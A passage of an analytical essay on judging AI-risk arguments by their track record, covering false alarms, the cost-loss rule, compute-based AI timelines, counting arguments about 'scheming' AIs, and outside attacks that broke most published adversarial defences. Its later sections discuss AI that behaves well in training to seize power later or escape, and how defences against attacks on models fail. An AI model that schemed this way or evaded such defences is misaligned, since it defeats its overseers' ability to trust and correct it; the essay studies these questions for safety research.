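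Many other examples are calls for regulation rather than forecasts of disaster. Rohit Krishnan, in Freethink's *The AI vibe shift*, points out that developers have trained models with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, once the supposed threshold of danger, and nothing terrible has happened. But that was a threshold for oversight, and regulators can set one, like a speed limit, without predicting disaster every time someone exceeds it.

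Some proposed thresholds for dangerous AI were badly chosen. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit, classed models trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁶ operations as capable of threatening human existence if their goals were seriously wrong. Meta had already released a model trained with more than 10²³ operations for anyone to download. People who remember this will reasonably give less weight to the next threshold The Future Society proposes.

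In December 2024 a defender of the AI safety movement asked on Twitter for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had already failed, and received none that qualified. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and many of them were sympathetic to the movement, so the lack of examples is weak evidence that none exist. A movement can also avoid failed predictions by not making any that could fail. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic people warning about AI, refuses to give dates. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2023 that AI would become smarter than people in 5 to 20 years, a forecast that can't be shown false before 2043.

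The defender who asked for failed predictions also proposed that if AI capable of taking power from humanity has not appeared by about 2035, it will be fair to say the movement raised a false alarm. More campaigners should commit to such deadlines. Until those dates pass, nobody can count these warnings as failures or successes.

### "But AI is different"

When sceptics cite a bad record, defenders of a warning often reply that AI is unlike anything in it. *But AI is Different*, a 2026 post, objects that this premise supports most arguments for AI catastrophe and that people accept it too easily. It gives three examples:

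- **Control:** People have controlled coerced populations for thousands of years, which suggests they could control AI. The reply is that a superintelligence would be far more capable than slaves were, and its goals less human.
- **Optimisation:** Humans and chimpanzees don't pursue a single goal at any cost. The reply is that a sufficiently intelligent system would find ways to do so.
- **Self-improvement:** No company has fired its programmers to buy more computing power, and progress depends on hardware that takes years to build. The reply is that a smarter system would find a way round the shortage.

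Each reply answers evidence about the past by imagining a future system so capable that the comparison no longer applies. *But AI is Different* calls this premise "self-sealing", because no fact about present systems can count against it. This would explain why well-informed people with the same evidence can give risk estimates as different as 1 and 50 percent. The post adds that historians still disagree about what ended slavery, even though they have the archives, so predictions about an unprecedented machine based on reasoning alone should be less reliable still.

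The post also asserts that arguments of this form have a poor forecasting record, without counting any. Its main historical example comes from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who noticed that the factions of the Russian Revolution argued fiercely about everything except what now seems most important for economic development, such as entrepreneurship. That is a good reason to expect that today's debaters have also missed something important, but it doesn't show how often people are wrong when they say that a new thing is different.

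In one reply, an AI agent called Luci, which disclosed that it had a stake in the question, argued that if nobody can reason reliably about an unprecedented system, then nobody can be confident that AI belongs with coerced populations or past panics either. Luci concluded that we should be very uncertain, and that uncertainty favours caution when one possible outcome is much worse than the others. Luci was right that the objection applies to both sides, but wide uncertainty doesn't determine how much caution is justified.

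Another reader defended a more limited use of history, arguing that past technologies are a good guide to how fast AI will spread through the economy. But the reader thought it would be a mistake to infer from electricity and television, which didn't automate all mental work, that AI won't either, because it is much clearer how AI could.

The self-improvement part of the premise is also easier to test than the charge of self-sealing suggests. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a project that tests whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research. Expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading agents produced, and the researchers plan to repeat the test with better models. Someone who expects AI to take over AI research can say when such papers should start to pass review. If they still fail after that date, that is evidence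 against the premise. No one has a comparable test of what a superintelligence would do with its power, so the criticism is stronger there.

### Four classes for AI

People who compare AI with the past choose very different cases:

| Reference class | Can anyone count the cases? | What the cases suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted apocalypses | A handful, mostly hard to score | Dates and vivid scenarios deserve distrust |
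| Fears about new technologies | Yes, from a list compiled without regard to outcome | Many fears are justified, but the harm is limited |
| General-purpose technologies | About two dozen | Large effects that take decades |
| More capable groups meeting less capable ones | Many, but nobody has a neutral list | The less capable group often loses control |

Mazur's list of health controversies provides a usable count for fears about new technologies, and more than half of the warnings on it proved valid. The list therefore gives little support for expecting AI to do no harm. But none of the warnings was about human extinction, so we can't use the list to estimate how likely that is.

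*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, classes AI with general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internet, which are used throughout the economy. It rejects the picture of AI as something like a separate species. General-purpose technologies spread slowly because people have to reorganise their work around them. American factories could buy electric motors in the 1880s, but they gained little productivity from them until the 1920s, when many had changed their layout to suit. Economic historians list about two dozen such technologies since the beginning of farming. None of them ended humanity, though nobody would be here to record one that had. Even if we ignore that problem, the rule of succession gives the next one a 1 in 26 chance of ending humanity after 24 safe cases.

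Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleague Rishi Bommasani restated the position in November 2026. They expect AI to improve quickly and to transform society, but they think the pace of that transformation depends mostly on people and organisations. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They think many AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics wrongly assume that superintelligence would remove such obstacles. They also criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed, and would ask how to make the trials faster.

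Their comparison with earlier technologies is not a reason to ignore warnings. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They expect very capable models to be widely available, so they want society to get better at withstanding misuse and accidents, and they consider this the most neglected defence.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes several claims in the 2025 essay, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can keep it safe through control alone, without giving it the right goals. *AI is not normal technology* raises the more basic objection that even if the effects arrive gradually, it doesn't follow that AI belongs with earlier technologies. This objection seems right. The history of electricity is good evidence about how long companies take to reorganise, but since electric motors don't make plans, it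 is no evidence about how a machine that does will behave.

People who fear losing control of AI prefer to compare it with the Spaniards who conquered the Aztecs and Incas, or with the modern humans who replaced the Neanderthals. The mechanism in these cases is more relevant, because the stronger side had goals and the means to pursue them. But historians record conquests more fully than uneventful meetings, and some weaker states, such as Siam, kept their independence. AI developers also try to shape their systems' goals, whereas the Aztecs had no part in shaping those of the Spaniards.

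The same history can support the opposite conclusion. People will probably stay in control if AI is like the coerced populations in *But AI is Different*, but probably not if it is like the conquistadors. Choosing between these comparisons requires knowing whether AI or people will be more capable, which is part of the debate. A forecaster can reasonably use the general-purpose technologies to estimate how fast AI will spread, but none of the four classes supplies a base rate for AI catastrophe.

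### The most influential time in history

The philosopher William MacAskill (2019) avoided this choice by using the class of all centuries. *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* examines the idea that people today can affect the long-run future more than people at any other time. This idea follows from some arguments about AI, in which whoever controls the first superintelligence will settle the future permanently.

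Suppose civilisation has a 0.01 percent chance of lasting a trillion years. That alone makes its expected future 100 million years, or a million centuries. If each century is equally likely to be the most influential, this one has a 1 in a million chance. Counting only the first tenth of that period raises the chance to 1 in 100,000.

Reaching a probability of 10 percent from there requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10,000. MacAskill thought the available arguments were much weaker than that. People in many other periods, such as the Reformation and the world wars, could also have found good reasons to think their time was decisive. If only one century in a hundred looks decisive when it isn't, the likelihood ratio is at most 100, which raises the probability to no more than 1 in 1,000. His final estimate was between 0.1 and 1 percent. He also thought people tend to overestimate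 the dangers of new technology, but he called his examples anecdotes and said he would love to see a thorough investigation.

Toby Ord replied that the conclusion depended mostly on the starting probability, which he thought was wrong. Events such as extinction can happen only once, so earlier centuries should get a higher probability than later ones. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries. If no such event has happened in that time, the rule of succession puts the chance for the next century at about 1 in 2,000. Ord preferred to measure history in human lives. About one in twenty of all the people who have ever lived is alive now, so the coming century makes up a much larger share of history by that measure, and the chance rises to about 5 percent.

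With MacAskill's upper limit of 100 for the likelihood ratio, Ord's two figures rise to about 5 and 84 percent, compared with MacAskill's 0.1 percent. So the conclusion depends almost entirely on the prior, and both priors have problems. MacAskill replied that Ord's method would give the first person who ever lived a 50 percent chance of being the strongest person ever. Ord said he would not use the method for qualities like strength, only where an early event prevents later ones. But he conceded that it gave only about a 1 in 2,000 chance that no decisive event would have happened by now, which "reflects poorly on the prior".

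MacAskill's prior has a different limitation. In a later note, he explained that he doubted the combined claim that this is the most influential century and that an enormous future lies ahead. That claim would be false if AI killed everyone in 2040 and nobody could have prevented it. A low prior for the claim therefore counts against the more hopeful idea that people alive now can prevent extinction and secure a future of millions of centuries, but it doesn't make extinction unlikely.

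### When a false alarm is worth heeding

People can be right to act on a warning they think is probably false. MacAskill gave a low estimate of the chance that this century is decisive, but he wrote that even at 0.1 percent, it might be right to spend significant resources preparing for that possibility.

If a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L, it saves p × L on average, where p is the probability that the harm would otherwise happen. It is therefore worth taking when p × L is greater than C, or

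p > C/L

This is the *cost-loss rule*. If the precaution works only some of the time, L has to be reduced in proportion.

Tornado warnings in the United States show how low this threshold can be. Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration’s National Weather Service*, define the false alarm ratio as the share of warnings that are not followed by a tornado. The National Weather Service currently aims to keep this ratio at or below 71 percent, so it can meet its official standard even when about seven in ten of its warnings are false. It met its goal in 9 of the last 12 years that Bewley, Brinson and colleagues reviewed.

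Suppose that taking shelter costs a family $10 worth of time and would prevent an average loss of $50,000 if a tornado hit their house. They should take shelter whenever the chance of a hit is above 1 in 5,000. If a tornado follows three warnings in ten, and each such tornado has a 1 in 300 chance of hitting any given house in the warned area, the chance of a hit after a warning is 1 in 1,000, five times the threshold. The family should keep heeding the warnings until about 94 percent of them are false.

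But people don't calculate like this, and false alarms do make them less careful. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornadoes in places with different false alarm ratios. With other factors held constant, a ratio one standard deviation higher was associated with 12 to 29 percent more expected deaths and 14 to 32 percent more expected injuries. This can happen even when residents don't know the local ratio. In a later survey, a county's actual ratio did not predict what people believed it to be, but did predict how they responded to warnings.

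Almost 80 percent of tornado warnings in Birmingham, Alabama, were false in 2011, a year of devastating tornadoes. The forecaster James Spann said he had no doubt the false alarms had killed people (*Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, The Christian Science Monitor).

Issuing fewer warnings has risks too. Bewley and colleagues found that the Weather Service had consistently missed its goals for detecting tornadoes and giving enough notice. *Southwest severe weather outbreak raises concerns about NWS warnings* (Gerard 2026) describes a storm in New Mexico in October for which forecasters issued no tornado warning, although the radar showed a clear sign of debris in the air. Simmons and Sutter estimated that false alarms and short notice affect casualties about equally, so the Service probably can't save lives by accepting many more false alarms to catch more tornadoes.

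People who warn about AI face the same trade-off, but they don't have thousands of scored warnings to learn from, as forecasters do. Exaggerating the danger of a present model may win attention, but it can make people less likely to listen when a more dangerous model appears. Stating a probability can limit this loss of trust. If someone says a model has a 2 percent chance of causing serious harm and it causes none, people have little reason to trust that person less.

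### Tiny probabilities and vast losses

The cost-loss rule seems to justify too much. If the possible loss is large enough, the probability needed to justify acting is almost zero, so any far-fetched story about the end of the world would justify any expense. This is the problem of Pascal's mugging again, and how serious it is here depends on the actual probability, cost and loss.

Suppose a safety programme costs $100 billion and has a 1 in 100 chance of preventing an AI catastrophe that would otherwise kill all eight billion people alive. Even if we value each life at only $1 million, far less than American regulators do, the loss would be $8,000 trillion, and the programme would prevent $80 trillion of it on average. The programme is therefore worth its cost if the probability of catastrophe is above 0.125 percent. An equally effective programme costing $10 trillion would need a probability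 above 12.5 percent. At Sempere's estimate of 10 percent, only the first programme would be worth its cost.

These probabilities are not tiny. People insure their houses against fires that strike far fewer than one home in a hundred each year, and nobody considers that a case of Pascal's mugging. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* counts it as a credible near-term risk if there is even a 1 percent chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that humanity might not survive. That seems a reasonable case for research and inexpensive precautions.

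The objection is much stronger against two other versions of the argument. In the first, people count everyone who might live in the future. With 10 quadrillion future lives at stake, the $10 trillion measure would need a probability of only about 1 in 10 million, and nobody can estimate a probability that small from informal arguments. Opposite stories also carry just as much weight, such as one in which stopping AI prevents a discovery that would have saved humanity from another catastrophe. In the second, people say only that they can't rule out a catastrophe. That could mean 1 percent or one in a billion, and the rule can't be applied until they give a number and a reason for it.

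Krishnan complains that people who fear AI want proof of its safety before anyone builds it. The cost-loss rule doesn't support that demand, because no one can prove that a probability is zero, and waiting would mean losing any cures and other benefits that AI would have brought. He proposes fixing problems as they appear, as engineers did with cars. This works when early failures are small enough to learn from, but people who warn about AI worry most about a failure that leaves no chance to try again.

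A bad record can still change which precautions are worth taking. Suppose someone starts with a 5 percent probability of catastrophe and divides the odds by 8 because of past false alarms, which leaves about 0.65 percent. The $100 billion programme is still worth its cost at that probability. An equally effective measure costing $1 trillion would be worth it at 5 percent but not at 0.65 percent, because the probability would have to be at least 1.25 percent to justify the cost.

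## Types of argument with a poor record inside AI safety research

People who cite old false alarms when judging AI safety are usually outside the field. Researchers in the field also judge each other's arguments by the record of similar ones, and they often have closer cases to compare.

### The trick that never works

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra wrote a report for Open Philanthropy on when AI might transform the world. She used biological quantities, such as the computing power of the human brain, to estimate how much computation it would take to train such an AI. She then estimated how fast the available computation was growing and worked out when there would be enough. According to Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), she estimated a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

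Eliezer Yudkowsky thought that people had tried this too often already. His reply, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), has the subtitle "The Trick That Never Works" and goes through four earlier attempts:

- In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated from the workings of the retina that a brain performs 10 trillion operations a second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed around 2010 and human-level AI to arrive with them. The computers came in 2008.
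- In 1999 Yudkowsky himself, then a teenager, gave 2020 as the most realistic date for an AI that would improve itself far beyond human ability.
- In 2001 Ray Kurzweil calculated that a $1,000 computer would match a brain in 2023.
- In about 2006 somebody on the internet added up the computation in all the brains that evolution produced before modern humans. The total was about 10⁴³ operations, and the person concluded that human-level AI was a long way off.

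This record contains fewer failures than the subtitle suggests. When Yudkowsky wrote, only Moravec's date and Yudkowsky's own had passed. Kurzweil's was two years away, and the person who expected a long wait had been right so far.

Yudkowsky wrote that earlier failures justify "defeasible skepticism, but not invincible skepticism", and he also argued that all these forecasts share a mistake. The amount of computation needed to build an AI depends on how much its builders know, so nobody can learn that amount from a brain. A brain also runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive in the year engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts.

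He was also suspicious of the date. Cotra's median was about thirty years away, which matched the writer Charles Platt's half-joking claim that every forecast puts human-level AI thirty years away.

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that Cotra had not assumed AI would arrive by the route in her report. If that route becomes affordable in 2050, somebody may find a cheaper one sooner, so he treated the estimate as a loose upper limit on when AI will arrive. He thought Platt's rule fitted the data poorly. His own median estimate was 40 years away, and people he knew had used Cotra's analysis to reach medians of 15 years or less.

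Karnofsky also denied that resembling Moravec's forecast should count against a forecast. Most people have always felt that human-level AI is nowhere close. Compared with that, Moravec's forecast of 2010 to 2020 would look impressive if human-level AI arrived around 2060, Karnofsky's median, and even more so if it arrived earlier, as Yudkowsky expected. But this assessment of Moravec depends on when human-level AI will arrive, which was the question in dispute.

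Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) checks Cotra's assumptions against five years of data, using figures that John Crox compiled for a report card on a later version of the model. Cotra was right that AI would improve mainly because companies used more computation, and her forecasts of spending and chip prices were close. But she expected effective computation, which accounts for better algorithms as well as more chips, to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold. Most of the error came from the algorithms, whose efficiency rose by about 200 percent a year instead of the 30 percent she had assumed.

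Suppose human-level AI needs a trillion times the effective computation of the best model of 2020. Reaching that level would take about 22 years at Cotra's rate and about 12 at the actual rate. Correcting only Cotra's figure for algorithms raises growth to 8.3-fold a year and shortens the wait to 13 years.

That figure came mainly from a single study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, a gain of about 68 percent a year. Cotra reduced the figure because researchers can't directly optimise the training of an AI that nobody has built yet, and she admitted she had done "very little research" on this part of the model. Later work showed that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones such as this.

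Alexander judges Cotra's headline date to be about twenty years too late. Human-level AI has not arrived, so he is comparing her date with the dates people now favour. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2026 still gave a median of 2050 for a demanding version of human-level AI, so Cotra's date may turn out to be more accurate than he judges.

Yudkowsky's own predictions have a mixed record. He thought Cotra's date was too late, and most people in the field now agree. But he expected some new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant, and Alexander sees no sign of one yet. He also suspected that scaling up the GPT design of the time would stop bringing improvements not far beyond GPT-3. Models have since gone much further, though partly through new training methods. He mocked the stranger biological quantities in Cotra's calculation, but removing all but the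 most plausible quantity barely changes the answer.

Moravec's and Cotra's forecasts seem to share a weakness that has little to do with biology. Both predicted the hardware well, but Moravec overestimated how fast researchers would learn to use it, and Cotra underestimated it. Errors in both directions are a reason to widen the range of dates, but not to move its middle earlier or later. Cotra's range was too narrow. By Alexander's account, her model gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as the current median.

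### More bad networks than good ones

Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines whether an AI might be a "schemer", meaning one that behaves well in training only because this will help it gain power later. Carlsmith put the probability at about 25 percent for a somewhat better-than-human model that has goals of its own and was trained by standard methods.

One argument for expecting schemers relies on counting the possibilities. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticised it in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) by making a parallel argument about overfitting, where a network memorises its training examples and fails on new ones.

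| | Scheming | Overfitting |
|---|---|---|
| Few ways to be good | An honest model needs fairly specific goals to do well in training | A network that generalises has to give fairly specific answers to new examples |
| Many ways to be bad | A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well in training serves them all | A network that overfits can do anything at all with new examples |
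| Conclusion | Training will probably produce a schemer | Training will probably produce a network that overfits |

The conclusion about overfitting is false. Belrose and Pope give the example of a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. The number of functions that fit those 992 problems has about 430 million digits, and nearly all of those functions give wrong answers to the other problems. The network still did well on problems it had not seen.

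Researchers have deliberately trained networks that were perfect on the training data but no better than chance on other data. These overfitted networks were often very similar to the ones that generalize well, which ordinary training finds, so ordinary training doesn't select at random from the networks that fit the training data.

Belrose and Pope conclude that both arguments misuse the *principle of indifference*, the rule that we should give every possibility the same probability if we have no reason to favour any. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges says that creationists reason in a similar way. They count the possible amino acid sequences in a protein, point out that hardly any would work, and conclude that nobody could expect to find a working one at random, but natural selection does not search at random.

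The addition network is enough to refute the claim that a bad outcome is likely whenever bad outcomes outnumber good ones. If people offer the argument only as a rule of thumb, the network is one failure in a record that also includes successes. For example, most lottery tickets lose, so anyone who infers that your ticket will lose is nearly always right.

Counting arguments work for lotteries because every ticket has the same chance, but they fail for proteins and neural networks because evolution and training strongly favour some outcomes over others. A single success rate for all counting arguments would therefore be of little use. To apply a counting argument to scheming, we need to know what training favours.

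Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted the ways to build each function, not the functions themselves. A function here is a complete list of answers, and there are far more ways to build a simple one. Suppose a network's settings consist of 20 bits. If memorising the training examples takes 12 of them, the other 8 can have any values, which makes 256 networks. If a general rule takes only 5 bits, the other 15 are free, which makes 32,768 networks. The networks that generalise then outnumber the ones that memorise by 128 to 1, as a correct count should show.

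Hubinger successfully defended counting as a method, but his reply doesn't establish how likely scheming is. He accepted in principle that one could count the settings of real neural networks, but he thought researchers did not yet understand them well enough, and he expected more from experiments. A later reviewer of the essay asked what counting adds if simple networks get more weight. Another reader answered that counting and simplicity amount to the same thing, since a simpler description leaves more of the network free to vary.

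Carlsmith defended a looser version of the counting argument, that we should take scheming seriously because there are many ways of being a schemer. Suppose Bob ate out in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about his tastes, we should give a high probability to Chinese food. Then we learn that Bob recently played golf, when he had 1,000 cinemas and 100 golf courses to choose from. We would have wrongly guessed the cinema by counting, but that is hardly a reason to change our minds about the restaurant.

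The fact that networks generalise is evidence against schemers only if whatever makes training favour networks that generalise also works against scheming. Training may favour these networks because they are simpler, but some people argue that schemers can have simpler goals than honest models. Carlsmith agreed that good evidence about what training favours would quickly outweigh any counting argument.

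Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming is "perhaps 0.1% or less". Going from 25% to 0.1% means dividing the odds by 333. The overfitting example can't justify that, because refuting one argument for scheming doesn't make scheming almost impossible. They also mention some direct evidence. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change gradually, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour abruptly when it saw a chance to escape. Such evidence could support a low figure, but they give it only a few lines.

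Researchers trained an AI on a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The AI learned to run to the right and ignore the coin. Moving the coin in about 2% of the training games fixed this, although countless other wrong goals would also have fitted the new games. This is a good sign that training can correct ordinary mistakes. But an AI that simple could not have pretended to want the coin, so the result is weak evidence about schemers, AIs that fake the goals their trainers want.

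*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) compares the dispute to Bertrand's paradox, a puzzle about how likely a random straight line across a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners touch the circle. The answer depends on how the line is chosen. It is 1/3 if we join two random points on the edge, 1/2 if we pick a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we pick a random point inside the circle as the middle of the line.

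The post's writer thinks a count of possible AI goals is some evidence of which goals an AI will have, and weaker evidence the less it relates to how companies train AI. A reader objected that friendly goals would be rare under almost any way of counting. The writer replied that this was "a counting argument about counting arguments", and later gave a counterexample from biology. Very few of the possible genomes for an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce legs, yet evolution has repeatedly produced them. Nobody knows yet how hard it is to make training favour friendly goals as evolution favours legs.

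### Defences that their designers could not break

A defence, in this field, is a change to an AI system that should keep it behaving properly when somebody deliberately tries to make it fail. Designers usually test a new defence themselves and report that it works. Three teams have checked such reports:

- Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one leading conference. They defeated six completely and one partly.
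- Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, defeated 13 out of 13.
- Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, defeated 12 out of 12. Most of those defences had originally reported that almost no attack succeeded.

Two defences out of 34 held up. The rule of succession gives the next one a chance of 3/36, or about 8 percent.

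This may understate how often defences hold up, because evaluators may prefer targets that look weak. The nine from 2018 were all the conference's defences of a particular type, so nobody had picked them for weakness. Based on those alone, the next defence has a 3/11 chance of holding up, or 27 percent. The teams chose the other 25 themselves, and none of them held up, which gives a chance of 1/27, or odds of 1 to 26. If the teams were three times as likely to choose a weak defence as a strong one, the odds become 3 to 26, or a chance of about 10 percent. Combining both groups on the same assumption gives about 15 percent.

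The correction could also go the other way, since defeating a famous and respected defence makes a better paper. The 34 cases are not fully independent, because Nicholas Carlini was on all three teams. They also differ in kind, since the first two evaluations tested defences for image classifiers and the latest tested defences for language models. The 15 percent figure is therefore rough. It estimates the chance that a defence works as well as its designers report, and a defence that falls short may still make misuse slower or more expensive.

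Designers can't raise the 15 percent figure much by pointing to their own tests, because the defences that failed had passed such tests too. An outside evaluation is better evidence. Suppose an outside team defeats nine in ten weak defences and never defeats a sound one. Surviving that team has a likelihood ratio of 10, which raises the probability that the defence is sound from 15 percent to about 64 percent. Surviving a second, equally good team that works independently raises it to about 95 percent.

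### Using a record on one's own work

Researchers can also learn from the record of their own programme. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside neural networks, had aimed to explain them fully. On 3 December 2026 Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that this had proved difficult and that the team would instead concentrate on safety work that could pay off within 18 months. A full explanation may still be possible. Translating a model's internal activity into text was going better. Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor its models, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

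A researcher with a new idea can use a track record in five steps:

1. **Name the form.** Write down the reasoning without its subject, for example "we tried to break it and failed, so it is secure". A poor label can hide what the cases have in common, as "biological" did for Moravec's and Cotra's forecasts. If the form is supposed to hold without exception, one clear counterexample refutes it and there is no need to count.
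2. **Count the cases.** Use a list that nobody chose by outcome, like the nine defences from 2018. If there isn't one, estimate how far selection may have distorted the list that exists.
3. **Find the cause of failure.** With the defences, a common cause was that the designers had not tried hard enough to defeat their own work.
4. **State what result would show that this case differs.** For a defence, it might be that outside experts who know exactly how it works still can't defeat it within a month. The researcher should write this down before the test begins.
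5. **Test it cheaply.** Outsiders can spend a few days on an early version before anyone builds the whole system. With a forecasting model, the researcher can vary each number in turn to see which ones move the answer most. In Cotra's model, this would have drawn attention to the figure for algorithms.

The history of neural networks shows why a poor record should not stop exploratory work. Yudkowsky recalls that when Moravec was writing, people could train networks only about three layers deep. In deeper networks, the signals that adjust the early layers either faded away or grew out of control. In 2006 Geoffrey Hinton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov were starting to publish a way to prepare a network before training it that avoided this problem. They knew why earlier attempts had failed, had a method aimed at that cause, and could test it by training a deeper network. Today's AI grew out of that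 line of research.

A poor record should count most against an argument when somebody is about to rely on its conclusion. Suppose a company wants to be 95 percent sure of a defence before trusting it with a dangerous model. Starting from 15 percent, it needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 108. Testing an idea requires much less confidence. If the first test takes two weeks and a success would save other researchers two years of work, the test is worth doing at any probability above about 2 percent. But the past success rate may overstate the new attempt's chances if it has the same flaw that made earlier attempts fail and nobody has a plan for removing it. The researcher should then look for such a plan before spending the two weeks.
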